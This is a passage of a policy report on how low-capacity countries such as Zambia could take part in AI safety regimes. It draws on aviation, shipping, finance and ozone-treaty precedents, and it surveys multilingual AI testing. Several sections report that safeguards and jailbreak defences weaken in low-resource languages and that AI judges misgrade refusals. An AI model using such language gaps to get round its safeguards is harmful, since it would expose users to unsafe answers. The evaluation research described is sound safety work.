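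Regional averages hide some large improvements. AFCAC reports a preliminary score of 91.4% for Nigeria, up from 70.2%, and the number of significant safety concerns in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to 3 in 2025. Fiji scored 76.25%, above the Asia-Pacific average of 66.6%, according to FBC News. A small or poor country can build a good regulator, though progress is not guaranteed. When ICAO compared countries' successive audits over ten years, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and stayed level or fell in 39, by an average of 15.

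The audits' effect on safety is harder to determine. Fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began in 1999, but ICAO also credits better technology and other oversight measures.

If AI audits were as slow as ICAO's, a regime that cut off uncertified countries could deny a state access to chips simply because auditors had not yet come. ICAO carried out only 20 audits and related checks in 2025 (*USOAP Insight*, 2026). At that rate, it would take nearly ten years to reach every member once. ICAO is considering time limits on old results but has not decided on any. By the end of 2024, six states (Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen) had never been audited.

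Aviation also has a rough equivalent of monitoring on request. Groups of states can delegate inspections to a regional safety organisation, which can pay ICAO to assess it. But ICAO warns that a state that delegates is still responsible for safety and needs enough staff of its own to deal with the regional organisation. The International AI Organization's monitoring service would therefore reduce the number of experts Zambia needed, but Zambia would still need some of its own.

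### Shipping: enforcement in port

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits its member states against its standards and helps them improve. Like ICAO, it has no power to punish them. Trager and colleagues describe it as a clearing house because governments learn from its audits which countries are falling short and act on this in their own ports.

A port authority can detain or turn away a ship from a non-compliant country. Ships that have called at that country's ports can also face expensive inspections and delays elsewhere. A weak regulator therefore imposes costs on its country's shipowners and on foreign companies that trade there, so both have reason to press for improvement.

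Trager and colleagues say that parts of this regime, like their own proposal, require states to write enforcement into domestic law, and that this has worked well. The comparison with AI is weaker at the border, because an inspector can board a ship, but a customer can download a model or use it over the internet without passing any checkpoint. Trager and colleagues concede that controls on software would need further development. Chips are much easier to stop at the border than models, so in practice enforcement might fall most heavily on countries trying to build their own computing capacity.

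### Finance: the cost of a bad mark

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), the G7 countries and the European Commission created it with eight other jurisdictions: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It has since admitted large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, but most countries that have to follow its standards are still not members.

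The FATF evaluates countries and publishes two lists. The *black list* names high-risk countries that do not cooperate in fixing their weaknesses. The *grey list* names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to work with the FATF to fix them. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen entries, including Barbados, Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Ghana, Jamaica, Senegal and Uganda, and none of the nineteen was a founder of the FATF.

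Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but a bank in London or New York may drop customers in a listed country if it decides that checking them costs more than their business is worth. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk. Economists have tried to measure how much money this keeps out of listed countries.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Its main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Listed countries often have other troubles that drive investors away, and the effect of these is hard to separate from the effect of listing. The paper considers 2,842 possible control variables, including combinations of factors such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates, which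 is far too many for an ordinary regression.

They used a technique called *lasso*, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes).

The second term is a penalty for complexity. The larger λ is, the more coefficients shrink to zero, leaving only the most useful variables. Kida and Paetzold applied lasso twice, first to find variables that predict capital inflows and then to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression that included every variable kept in either round and an indicator for grey-listing. The second round guards against dropping a variable that matters because it affects a country's chance of being listed.

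They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, that is about $760 million less in a quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

This estimate probably overstates the effect of the listing itself. It covers the three quarters before and after the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the fall is 4.8%. Kida and Paetzold also found that money began to leave a few quarters before the announcement, which could mean that local investors expected the listing or were reacting to some other trouble. Lasso can control only for factors that have been measured. Several earlier studies found small effects or none.

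Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. They found that listing reduces inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the same $40 billion economy. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. They suggest that a foreign bank can cut a relationship quickly but has to pay to rebuild it.

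Even the smaller estimate is a heavy penalty for countries that are, by the list's definition, cooperating. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. The studies are good evidence that a bad rating from an international body can hurt a poor country, but they provide none that the underlying standard works.

The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether a country's system works in practice. Lagarda and Verastegui note that this may be harder to achieve than passing the right laws, and ICAO's scores suggest that poor countries will find it especially hard.

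The other change, made in October 2024, protects some of them. When the FATF chooses countries for the close review that can lead to listing, it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will give priority to one of the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Zambia, only if it decides that the country poses a significant risk. That country can then have two years to make progress before listing, instead of the usual one. Barbados, a small country with a high income, does not get this special treatment.

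### When a certificate opens a market

Certification helps a small state most when foreigners already shut out its products or services because they distrust its regulator. The EU had shut out Kyrgyz airlines for this reason, and a good audit gave it grounds to let them in. AI products face few such barriers so far, so at first a certificate would mostly preserve access that small states already have. It would become more valuable if buyers began to refuse AI from poorly regulated countries even without trade rules requiring them to.

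AI auditors should also leave out questions that do not apply to a country, as ICAO's do. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre should not have to prove that it can supervise frontier training. Zambia, for example, might have to show that it knows who runs large data centres on its territory, that it can act if one of them breaks the rules, and that it reports serious incidents. It could probably meet that standard with a small staff and some outside help.

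Certification punishes countries for lacking capacity when penalties come before help, or when the regime treats governments that cannot comply like those that refuse to. The grey list formally separates the two groups, but banks and investors still pull back from the cooperating countries. Cloud providers and chip sellers might also pull back, since a small country's business may not justify the legal risk. An AI regime would do better not to publish a list of countries that are making an honest effort, and to exempt chips for ordinary uses, such as running a hospital's software, from the export ban. Giving countries more time to comply would also help, provided that someone pays for inspectors in the meantime.

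Judging whole countries is also unfair to good companies in countries with poor regulation. The EU can ban a single airline, as it did with Air Express Algeria in the same update that lifted its ban on the Kyrgyz carriers, according to Rus Tourism News. An AI regime could similarly make exceptions for individual companies, letting one from an uncertified country sell abroad once the organisation had inspected it. A country should keep its access until its first audit.

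## Duties that grow with a country's capacity

A country with no AI inspectors today may have twenty in ten years. A safety regime can therefore increase the country's duties as its capacity grows, rather than exempting it permanently or punishing it for breaking rules it cannot yet apply. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, gives developing countries more time to comply and pays their costs of doing so. The World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures lets a country delay a duty until it has received help. A 2026 proposal for AI would keep the binding duties so narrow that most countries would have almost none.

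Demand for this kind of arrangement is strong. Diplomats and officials who met in New York in February 2026 wanted AI rules to be "usable across vastly different capacity contexts", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They also worried that complicated compliance requirements would shut out small firms.

### More time, with the costs paid

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Developing countries could delay the main controls for ten years under the terms reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. A country could use the delay only to meet its "basic domestic needs", and its annual consumption of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) had to stay within 0.3 kilograms per person.

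For a country of 20 million people, that ceiling was 6,000 tonnes a year. Cuts then started from the country's average consumption in 1995–1997 or from the ceiling, whichever was lower, so a country that averaged 4,000 tonnes had to cut from 4,000. A similar limit on production made it harder to build up a large export industry during the grace period.

The parties later wrote separate timetables for newer chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. The main group of developing countries had to freeze its consumption in 2024 and must cut it to 20% of a baseline by 2045. A smaller group has until 2028 to freeze and until 2047 to reach 15%. Dates this far ahead suit factories that last for decades, but they would work poorly for AI because nobody can now describe the systems that a duty set for 2045 would cover.

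The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the *agreed incremental costs* of compliance, meaning the cost beyond what a company or government would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line that would cost $2 million with the old chemical and $2.6 million with a safe one. The fund would pay the $600,000 difference. The costs have to be "agreed" because somebody must settle what the factory would have bought without the treaty.

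The Multilateral Fund also pays for closing chemical plants, running national ozone offices, and training technicians and customs officers. The offices and training are closest to what an AI regime would need, since a country that imports its models has no factories to convert.

A committee of fourteen oversees the money. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page, seven members come from developing countries and seven from the rest, and the chair alternates between the groups. The members seek consensus first, but if they fail, the committee's terms of reference, from the Ozone Secretariat, require two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. With all fourteen voting, ten votes meet the two-thirds threshold, but four members of either group can still block a decision because the other three are not a majority of that group.

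Formal votes are rare under the Protocol. In July 2026, two candidates from Eastern Europe were competing for one seat on the non-compliance committee. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an official warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's 40 years. The voting rule probably still matters, because members negotiate more seriously when they know the other group can block them.

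A developing country also has some protection if the donors do not pay. Once it has taken all practicable steps, it can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the finance or technology has not arrived. The parties must consider the matter at their next meeting and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then, but the notification does not entitle the country to the money.

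Countries that stayed out faced limits on trade in the controlled chemicals, under an article that the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists as "Control of Trade with Non-Parties". In the earlier example, a country gained by joining if *M* + *A* > *C* + *D*. In the ozone agreement, the trade limits raised *M* (market access), the fund raised *A* (assistance) and the ten-year delay lowered *C* (compliance).

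The treaty now has 198 parties, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Vietnam, which joined in 1994, has stopped consuming CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that Vietnam's ozone work has prevented greenhouse gas emissions equal to about 260 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is hard to say how much of this success came from the delay, the fund or the trade limits, because developing countries got all three together.

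The fund has recently become the weak point. The Protocol's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over, allAfrica reports. That is 41% to 57% of the estimated need, and 28% less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026.

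According to the campaign group EIA, the United States had argued that the previous sum was too high and that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The large carry-over partly supports this argument. But the treaty's deadlines stay the same when the budget shrinks, so a country that runs short of money would have to make its case through the notification procedure.

Compliance with ozone rules is also easier to check than compliance with AI rules would be, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air and compare the result with what governments report. They have found much more of one gas, HFC-23, than reported emissions would account for. No instrument detects unsafe AI from outside, so if AI rules gave countries ten extra years to comply, it would be harder to find out how those countries had used the time.

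### Duties that wait for help

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, commits members to faster and more predictable customs procedures. Its 36 measures range from publishing the rules to running a "single window", where traders submit all their documents in one place. By February 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified it, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026).

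Under the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement*, each developing country sorts the agreement's measures into three categories for itself. It applies Category A measures as soon as the agreement takes effect, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries. It applies Category B measures after a delay, and for Category C measures it needs outside help as well as a delay.

Putting a measure in Category C started a negotiation with donors. When the agreement took effect, a developing country had to list the measure, suggest a date for applying it and describe the help it needed. The country and its donors then had a year to report what they had arranged and another 18 months to report progress. By the end of those 18 months, the country also had to set a definitive date. The least developed countries had five and a half years: one to list their measures, another to describe their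 needs, two to arrange help and 18 months to settle the dates. Countries could ask for more time, but one that missed the deadline without asking had to apply the measure within a year of it.

A country that expects to miss its date must give 120 days' notice, or 90 if it is among the least developed. It then automatically gets up to 18 more months, or up to three more years if it is a least developed country. For a longer or second extension, it must ask the committee of WTO members that oversees the agreement.

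If the country still lacks capacity, it can declare that it is unable to apply a Category C measure. The committee must then appoint five independent experts within 60 days, and they have 120 days to make a recommendation. Other members cannot bring a trade dispute over the measure until the committee has met to consider the recommendation. For a least developed country, this protection can last up to two years longer. Under the agreement's general principles, a country does not have to apply a measure until it has acquired the capacity to do so, so a duty could be delayed indefinitely.

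Donors promise much less in return. They "agree to facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms, but do not commit to an amount. The Enhanced Integrated Framework (2019), a programme that helps the least developed countries to trade, called this a legal obligation to provide assistance. That seems to overstate the commitment, since a poor country cannot make any particular donor pay and can only withhold the reform the donor wants.

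The agreement is doing well on paper, with an overall rate of implementation commitments of 89.6%, according to the WTO's *Implementation commitments by grouping (developed, developing and LDC Members)* (2026). In 2025, when the overall rate was 82.2%, the WTO put developed members at 100% and developing members at 86.0%. The least developed were at 54.8%, up from 24.7% in May 2019. Some members are far behind their group's average. Gabon, a developing member, is at 17.2% (WTO, 2026). In 2024 the WTO listed one member with more than half of its commitments dependent on help and dated between 2036 and 2050.

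These rates are based on what governments have notified, and actual implementation is often lower. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) compared notifications with assessments in 26 developing and least developed countries. In 77% of cases, countries had done less than they had notified. Governments would probably overstate their progress in a similar way under an AI regime that relied on self-reporting.

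The record on assistance is patchy too. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counts 1,144 measures that 97 members placed in Category C. Donors have arranged help for 296 of them, and countries have carried out 31 with their own money. Another 150 have no donor, and the WTO does not know the status of the other 667 (58%). UNCTAD reports that support for this work has declined over the past five years.

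Fifty members have requested a total of 364 extensions, about three-quarters of them for Category C measures, and ten members have reached their third request. But 23 members finished 156 measures an average of 20 months early, so countries that set their own deadlines do not always set lax ones.

Delaying poor countries' duties until they receive help is fair to them, but it makes the whole regime's progress depend on donors' budgets. This is a bigger problem for AI than for customs. A slow customs office mostly hurts its own country's traders, but when a country cannot report a dangerous fault in a model, every other user of that model remains exposed to it.

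### Binding rules for the most powerful systems only

A regime can also spare poor countries by placing few binding obligations on them. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes three layers of rules. The binding layer would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to systems that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and that have shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

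In the next layer, countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, incident reports and documentation. Each country would still decide everything else for itself, including rules on how people may use AI.

Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed to require extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and left the rest of banking to national regulators. They identify these banks partly by size and partly by judging how connected and hard to replace they are. The AI version would similarly combine a measure of computation with a judgment about capability.

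Zambia hosts no system near the threshold, so it would have almost no duties under the binding layer and would not need an extension or a grant to comply. It could still keep a model off its power grid. But it could demand little from others, and would have to rely on voluntary cooperation to see a developer's test report. Stauffacher doubts that most countries would accept binding rules on these terms alone, and includes access to AI in the same bargain.

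There is little agreement on where the threshold should be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Stauffacher's upper figure is a million times the lowest of these. A high threshold keeps the binding layer narrow but misses dangerous models that developers have trained efficiently. Because any fixed number goes out of date, Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold regularly. Scholefield and colleagues cite one suggestion to revise such thresholds every couple of months, which would be very fast for a UN body.

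The capability condition also has a gap. The first developer to reach a dangerous level would meet the condition by being well beyond the previous state of the art, but a rival that reached the same level six months later might not. A list of specific dangerous abilities, like the Venice scientists' red lines, would cover both.

### A schedule for Zambia

An AI regime could combine these approaches by applying strict rules to frontier systems everywhere and setting a separate timetable for each government's own duties. The table shows what Zambia might agree to if the regime took effect in January 2028. The dates and terms are invented.

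| Zambia's duty | Starts | Help | If Zambia is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a contact point for AI incidents | January 2028 | Advice and a standard reporting form | A regional office takes over the work |
| Test AI systems before the government buys them | January 2031 | A fund pays the extra cost of testing | One automatic extension, to January 2034 at the latest |
| License large data centres | Once Zambia has a trained inspectorate | A fund pays for training and early salaries | International inspectors check any large data centre |

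The contact point would pass on urgent warnings from abroad and report serious incidents at home. Zambia could give the job to an existing cybersecurity team. Even this may be hard to set up. The customs agreement requires countries to run "enquiry points", which answer traders' questions. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Definitive Implementation Dates* (2025) shows deadlines for these still to come in Mali (December 2026), Egypt (June 2027) and Kenya (September 2027), about ten years after the agreement took effect. An AI regime should therefore require very little at first, perhaps two named officials and a phone line that is always staffed. It could also let neighbours share an office. The Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement* describes this option for enquiry points.

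Government purchases are a sensible next step because there are few of them and the seller wants the contract. The energy ministry would ask for proof that the developer had tested the version on sale. It would then run some checks of its own, using the equipment in Zambian power stations and the languages their operators speak. Three years should be enough to train a small team. If the checks added $40,000 to a $1 million contract, the fund would pay the $40,000, just as the Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of a cleaner factory.

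The data centre duty depends on how the agreement defines a "trained inspectorate". Without a definition, Zambia could put off the duty forever by hiring no one, and donors could claim to have created an inspectorate after a one-week workshop. The agreement might require six inspectors who have finished their training and completed two supervised inspections, with salaries guaranteed for three years. A panel with equal numbers from donor and recipient countries could decide when Zambia had met the condition. Zambia should not lose market access while it waits for donor money.

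### Would lighter duties create havens?

One objection is that developers will go wherever the duties are lightest. Scholefield and colleagues note that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Under the schedule above, Zambia might have no inspectors of its own for ten years, and its government might welcome the investment. One very large data centre in a country with no inspectors would be enough to cause trouble, even though few countries could host frontier training.

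Ozone negotiators had a similar worry about chemical makers, which is a good reason to limit a grace period to domestic needs and a fixed amount per person. An AI regime could set a similar limit by ending a country's grace period once it hosts a data centre above a certain size.

It would be better to attach the strictest duties to the AI system. Stauffacher wants safety rules to "follow what systems can do, not who built them". A company that trained a frontier model in Zambia would then owe the same safety case and audits as it would in California, from the first day. The extra time would apply only to the Zambian government's own work. Attaching duties to systems would also avoid a problem with copying the Montreal Protocol's categories, which class China as a developing country and so would give a frontier state lighter duties.

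A rule that binds a developer in Zambia has little effect if nobody there can inspect the data centre, so the schedule provides for international inspectors until the country has its own. The developer's home government could also apply its own rules to the company's training abroad, and chip exporters could refuse to supply large sites that would not admit inspectors. If governments did none of this, developers could avoid the treaty's requirements by training in countries with lighter duties.

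Misuse is harder to prevent this way, because duties on the original developer don't stop a criminal group that has downloaded an open model. Stauffacher also warns that capable models are moving onto smaller devices, out of reach of rules that rely on large data centres. An earlier deadline would not give Zambia a police force able to investigate such a group. Donors who worry about this kind of haven should pay for the contact point and police training well before the data centre inspectors.

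## Who does the testing when a country has few testers

The schedule for Zambia gave its government three years to train a team that would test AI systems before buying them. That team would need computers, access to the models, staff with scarce skills, legal permission to use the necessary data, and tests that work in Bemba as well as English. Most developing countries are short of all of these. This creates an *assurance gap* between countries that can check AI systems themselves and countries that have to rely on what others say about them.

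### What the testers lack

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's February 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines this gap. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, including people from auditing firms, universities and civil society.

Many of them named computing power as a major obstacle. Dias estimates that a team needs at least four to eight specialised chips to test a medium-sized or large model on its own machines. Renting chips from Google's cloud costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the most powerful.

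Testers also have to pay to use closed models, which run only on the developer's computers. HELM, a broad set of Stanford tests, evaluated 30 models on 42 scenarios. This cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 hours of chip time for the open ones. A team running eight chips day and night would need more than three months to test the open models. But a regulator checking one model would pay far less, so a shortage of staff is probably a bigger problem than fees.

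Testing requires people who know machine learning and statistics, and others who know the law, the local languages and the job the AI will do. Training them is expensive, and many then leave for better pay abroad. Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025 the American safety institute had $82 million, Britain's $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. Brazil's allocation is less than a fifth of Canada's, though these budgets may not cover the same work.

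Laws, or the lack of them, can also hinder testing. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use expensive techniques that leave personal data on local devices, because several countries in the region restrict its transfer. Dias thinks that anonymising the data could have protected people equally well for much less money. American law also stops companies from giving users' messages to foreign authorities without a suitable treaty or agreement. Most developing countries have no law that requires anyone to test AI, so local testers have few customers. One interviewee said that the companies paying for tests were mainly those with foreign clients, who have to satisfy rules such as the EU's AI Act.

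### Rebuilding a bias test for India

Missing tests are the hardest gap to see from abroad, because a test made elsewhere will still produce a score. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, was written for the United States. Its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something. In one, a grandfather and grandson are walking slowly home from a shop, and the model is asked who was struggling. Unless the text identifies that person, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

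BBQ has no questions about caste. In *BharatBBQ*, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) rebuilt it for India, beginning with the stereotypes. They received 241 responses to an open questionnaire and kept stereotypes that at least three people had mentioned. They added others from earlier research, then looked for news reports or studies confirming that each one was common in India, which left 307.

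They then checked BBQ's question templates by hand. They left out the race categories. Of the remaining templates, they removed 16, including one based on a stereotype about Jewish people that is uncommon in India, kept 164 unchanged, and adapted 20, for instance by replacing an American supermarket with an Indian one. They also wrote 139 new templates, including 25 on caste and 41 on regional identity, and two people familiar with Indian society had to approve each new one. Filling in the templates with different names and groups produced 49,108 English examples.

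Software translated these into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese. To check the results, Tomar and colleagues had the software translate them back into English and scored how close each was in meaning to the original. They accepted examples that scored above 0.75, and one person per language corrected the rest. Two people per language also rated a sample. Nobody could easily have read all 343,756 translations, though Dias's summary gives the impression that people verified every one.

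The last step was a new measure of bias. An existing score for questions whose answer should be "unknown" is

bias score = (answers naming the stereotyped group − answers naming the other group) ÷ questions.

The questions come in pairs, with one asking who was struggling to walk and the other asking who was walking easily. Suppose a model answers 50 such pairs, always saying that the grandfather struggled and the grandson walked easily. It names each of them 50 times, so its bias score is (50 − 50) ÷ 100 = 0, although every answer follows the stereotype. The new score counts answers that fit the stereotype, whichever person they name, so this model scores 100 ÷ 100 = 1. A model that guessed at random and never answered "unknown" would score about 0.5, so the new score can be interpreted only alongside the model's accuracy.

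The rebuilt test found bias that the American one had missed, even in English. On questions about disability, a small Llama model from Meta had a bias score of 0.11 on BBQ and 0.33 on the Indian version. Translating BBQ into Hindi would not have revealed this, because the content of the questions was different. The tests covered only small open models that are now old, so the results are better evidence about test design than about current AI.

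### How much safety changes with the language

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, which native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. Another model, GPT-4o, labeled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages.

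That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. If a model gave its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently, it would give the same label in all twelve languages for only about 12% of prompts, since 0.84¹² ≈ 0.12. A switch from a safe answer to a refusal also counts as a disagreement, though both are harmless. The labels contain errors too. When people checked 3,000 of them, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

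The share of unsafe answers is more useful to a regulator. It was 18.7% overall but nearly 50% for an old Qwen model, so the choice of model matters a lot.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one small Llama model with the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). The gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), but software classified the answers and no native speakers checked the classifications.

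*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some evidence of why this happens. It examined the signal inside models that is associated with refusing a harmful request in English. When the request was in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of the signal remained for most combinations of model and language. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the request without connecting it to a refusal.

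A model can also look safe because it understands a language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that most models' Yoruba was so poor that attempts to draw out harmful answers often failed for that reason alone. A later model with better Yoruba could therefore be more dangerous, unless its developer had also taught it what to refuse in Yoruba. A regulator could not detect this risk from last year's good score.

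### Joint tests and Kenya's part in them

The network of safety institutes that Kenya helped to found has been working on these problems through joint tests. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the same ten members that the network had at its launch. Dias notes that Kenya is the only developing country among them, although India and China also have safety institutes.

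The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, presents it as a proof of concept. Singapore then led a much larger second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and the participating institutes checked the answers in languages their staff knew.

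On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, and both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English. Defences against *jailbreaking* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) were the weakest. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

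Kenya's institute analysed the Kiswahili answers and found that models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer before refusing, or mixed English into their replies. It also caught errors by the AI judge, a third model that graded the answers. One reply began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model had not refused. Such mistakes are easy for a Kiswahili speaker to notice and almost impossible for a tester who knows only English.

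The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which covered phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Britain led separate cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

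The larger model passed about 46% of the fraud and leak tasks and the smaller one 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail the test if technical problems kept it from completing a harmless task. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models. AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

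NAAIMES (2026), the renamed network, has published guidance on automated tests because it expects countries new to testing to begin with them. Automated tests need fewer staff, but the automated judges are least reliable in some of the languages for which outside help is hardest to find. A new team should have people check a sample of the judges' grades in each language before trusting the rest.

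Kenya's work shows that a small institute can contribute something larger ones lack. But both exercises were mainly about improving testing methods, and neither gave Kenya a finding it could use to approve or reject a particular product.

### Who can refuse access

Public models are enough for language tests like these. Other kinds of testing need much more from the developer.

| Kind of test | What testers need | Who can refuse |
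|---|---|---|
| Asking a closed model questions | A paid account | The developer |
| Running or studying an open model | The downloaded model and enough computing power | Nobody, once the model is public |
| Studying a closed model's internal workings | Special access to the model itself | The developer |
| Testing a finished product, such as a hospital chatbot | The product, with its instructions and filters | The company that sells or runs it |
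| Testing a model before release | An early copy | The developer, unless the law requires access |
| Auditing a developer's safety practices | Staff, systems and records | The developer, unless the law requires access |

Zambia could do the first two with a small budget. It could also make testing the finished product a condition of government contracts. Dias recommends testing finished products in developing countries anyway, since local companies often build on models from abroad and can introduce new faults.

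Zambia is unlikely to reach the last two rows by itself, because early access goes mostly to the American and British institutes. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said that this kind of testing depends on national security expertise that those two institutes have, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft plans to share methods through the international network, but that would not in itself give other countries access to its models.

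Even powerful governments often need a developer's consent to test its models. The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities, completed in August, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). If frontier states made testing mandatory, developers could no longer refuse their home regulators, but they could still refuse Zambia's unless the law also covered foreign testers.

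Outside auditors could partly make up for a country's shortage of testers. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a call for every frontier company to take in independent evaluators. These evaluators would control what they publish, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. The disclosure would help an importing country judge the results, since a finding of no dangerous abilities means little if the auditor had only two days and a public account.

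### Four ways to get the work done

A country with few testers can build its own institute, share a laboratory with its neighbours, rely on results from elsewhere, or ask an international body for help.

| | Cost to the country | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | Highest, from a few million dollars a year | Years to build, then quick | Chooses its own tests and makes its own decisions |
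| Shared regional laboratory | Moderate, split among members | Slow to agree on, then fairly quick | Shares the choice of tests but can keep the final decision |
| Another country's results | Lowest, a few people to read reports | Quickest, once a report exists | No say over the tests but can keep the final decision |
| International body on request | Low if richer members pay | Depends on the queue | Chooses when to ask but not necessarily how to test |

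A national institute gives a country the most independence, but small countries would struggle to staff one. Brazil's $7 million would be a large sum for Zambia, and a few resignations could leave Zambia's institute without testers. A country can start small, because Britain and Singapore both offer free testing software.

Regional laboratories make the most sense for testing AI in languages that countries share. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one set of tests could serve all three. Zambia shares Nyanja with Malawi and Mozambique. In Southeast Asia, the national programme AI Singapore has already built SEA-HELM, a set of tests that covers several of the region's languages. Dias also suggests that developing countries pool data and computing power. The main risk is that the host country will put its own priorities first, so members should share control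 of the budget and the list of tests.

An international body would suit occasional, difficult jobs, such as a second opinion on a model for the power grid. It would examine a product for the country that wanted to buy it, whereas the proposed International AI Organization would monitor companies. It would still need the developer's cooperation, and countries might have to wait their turn, given that aviation has only 20 audits a year.

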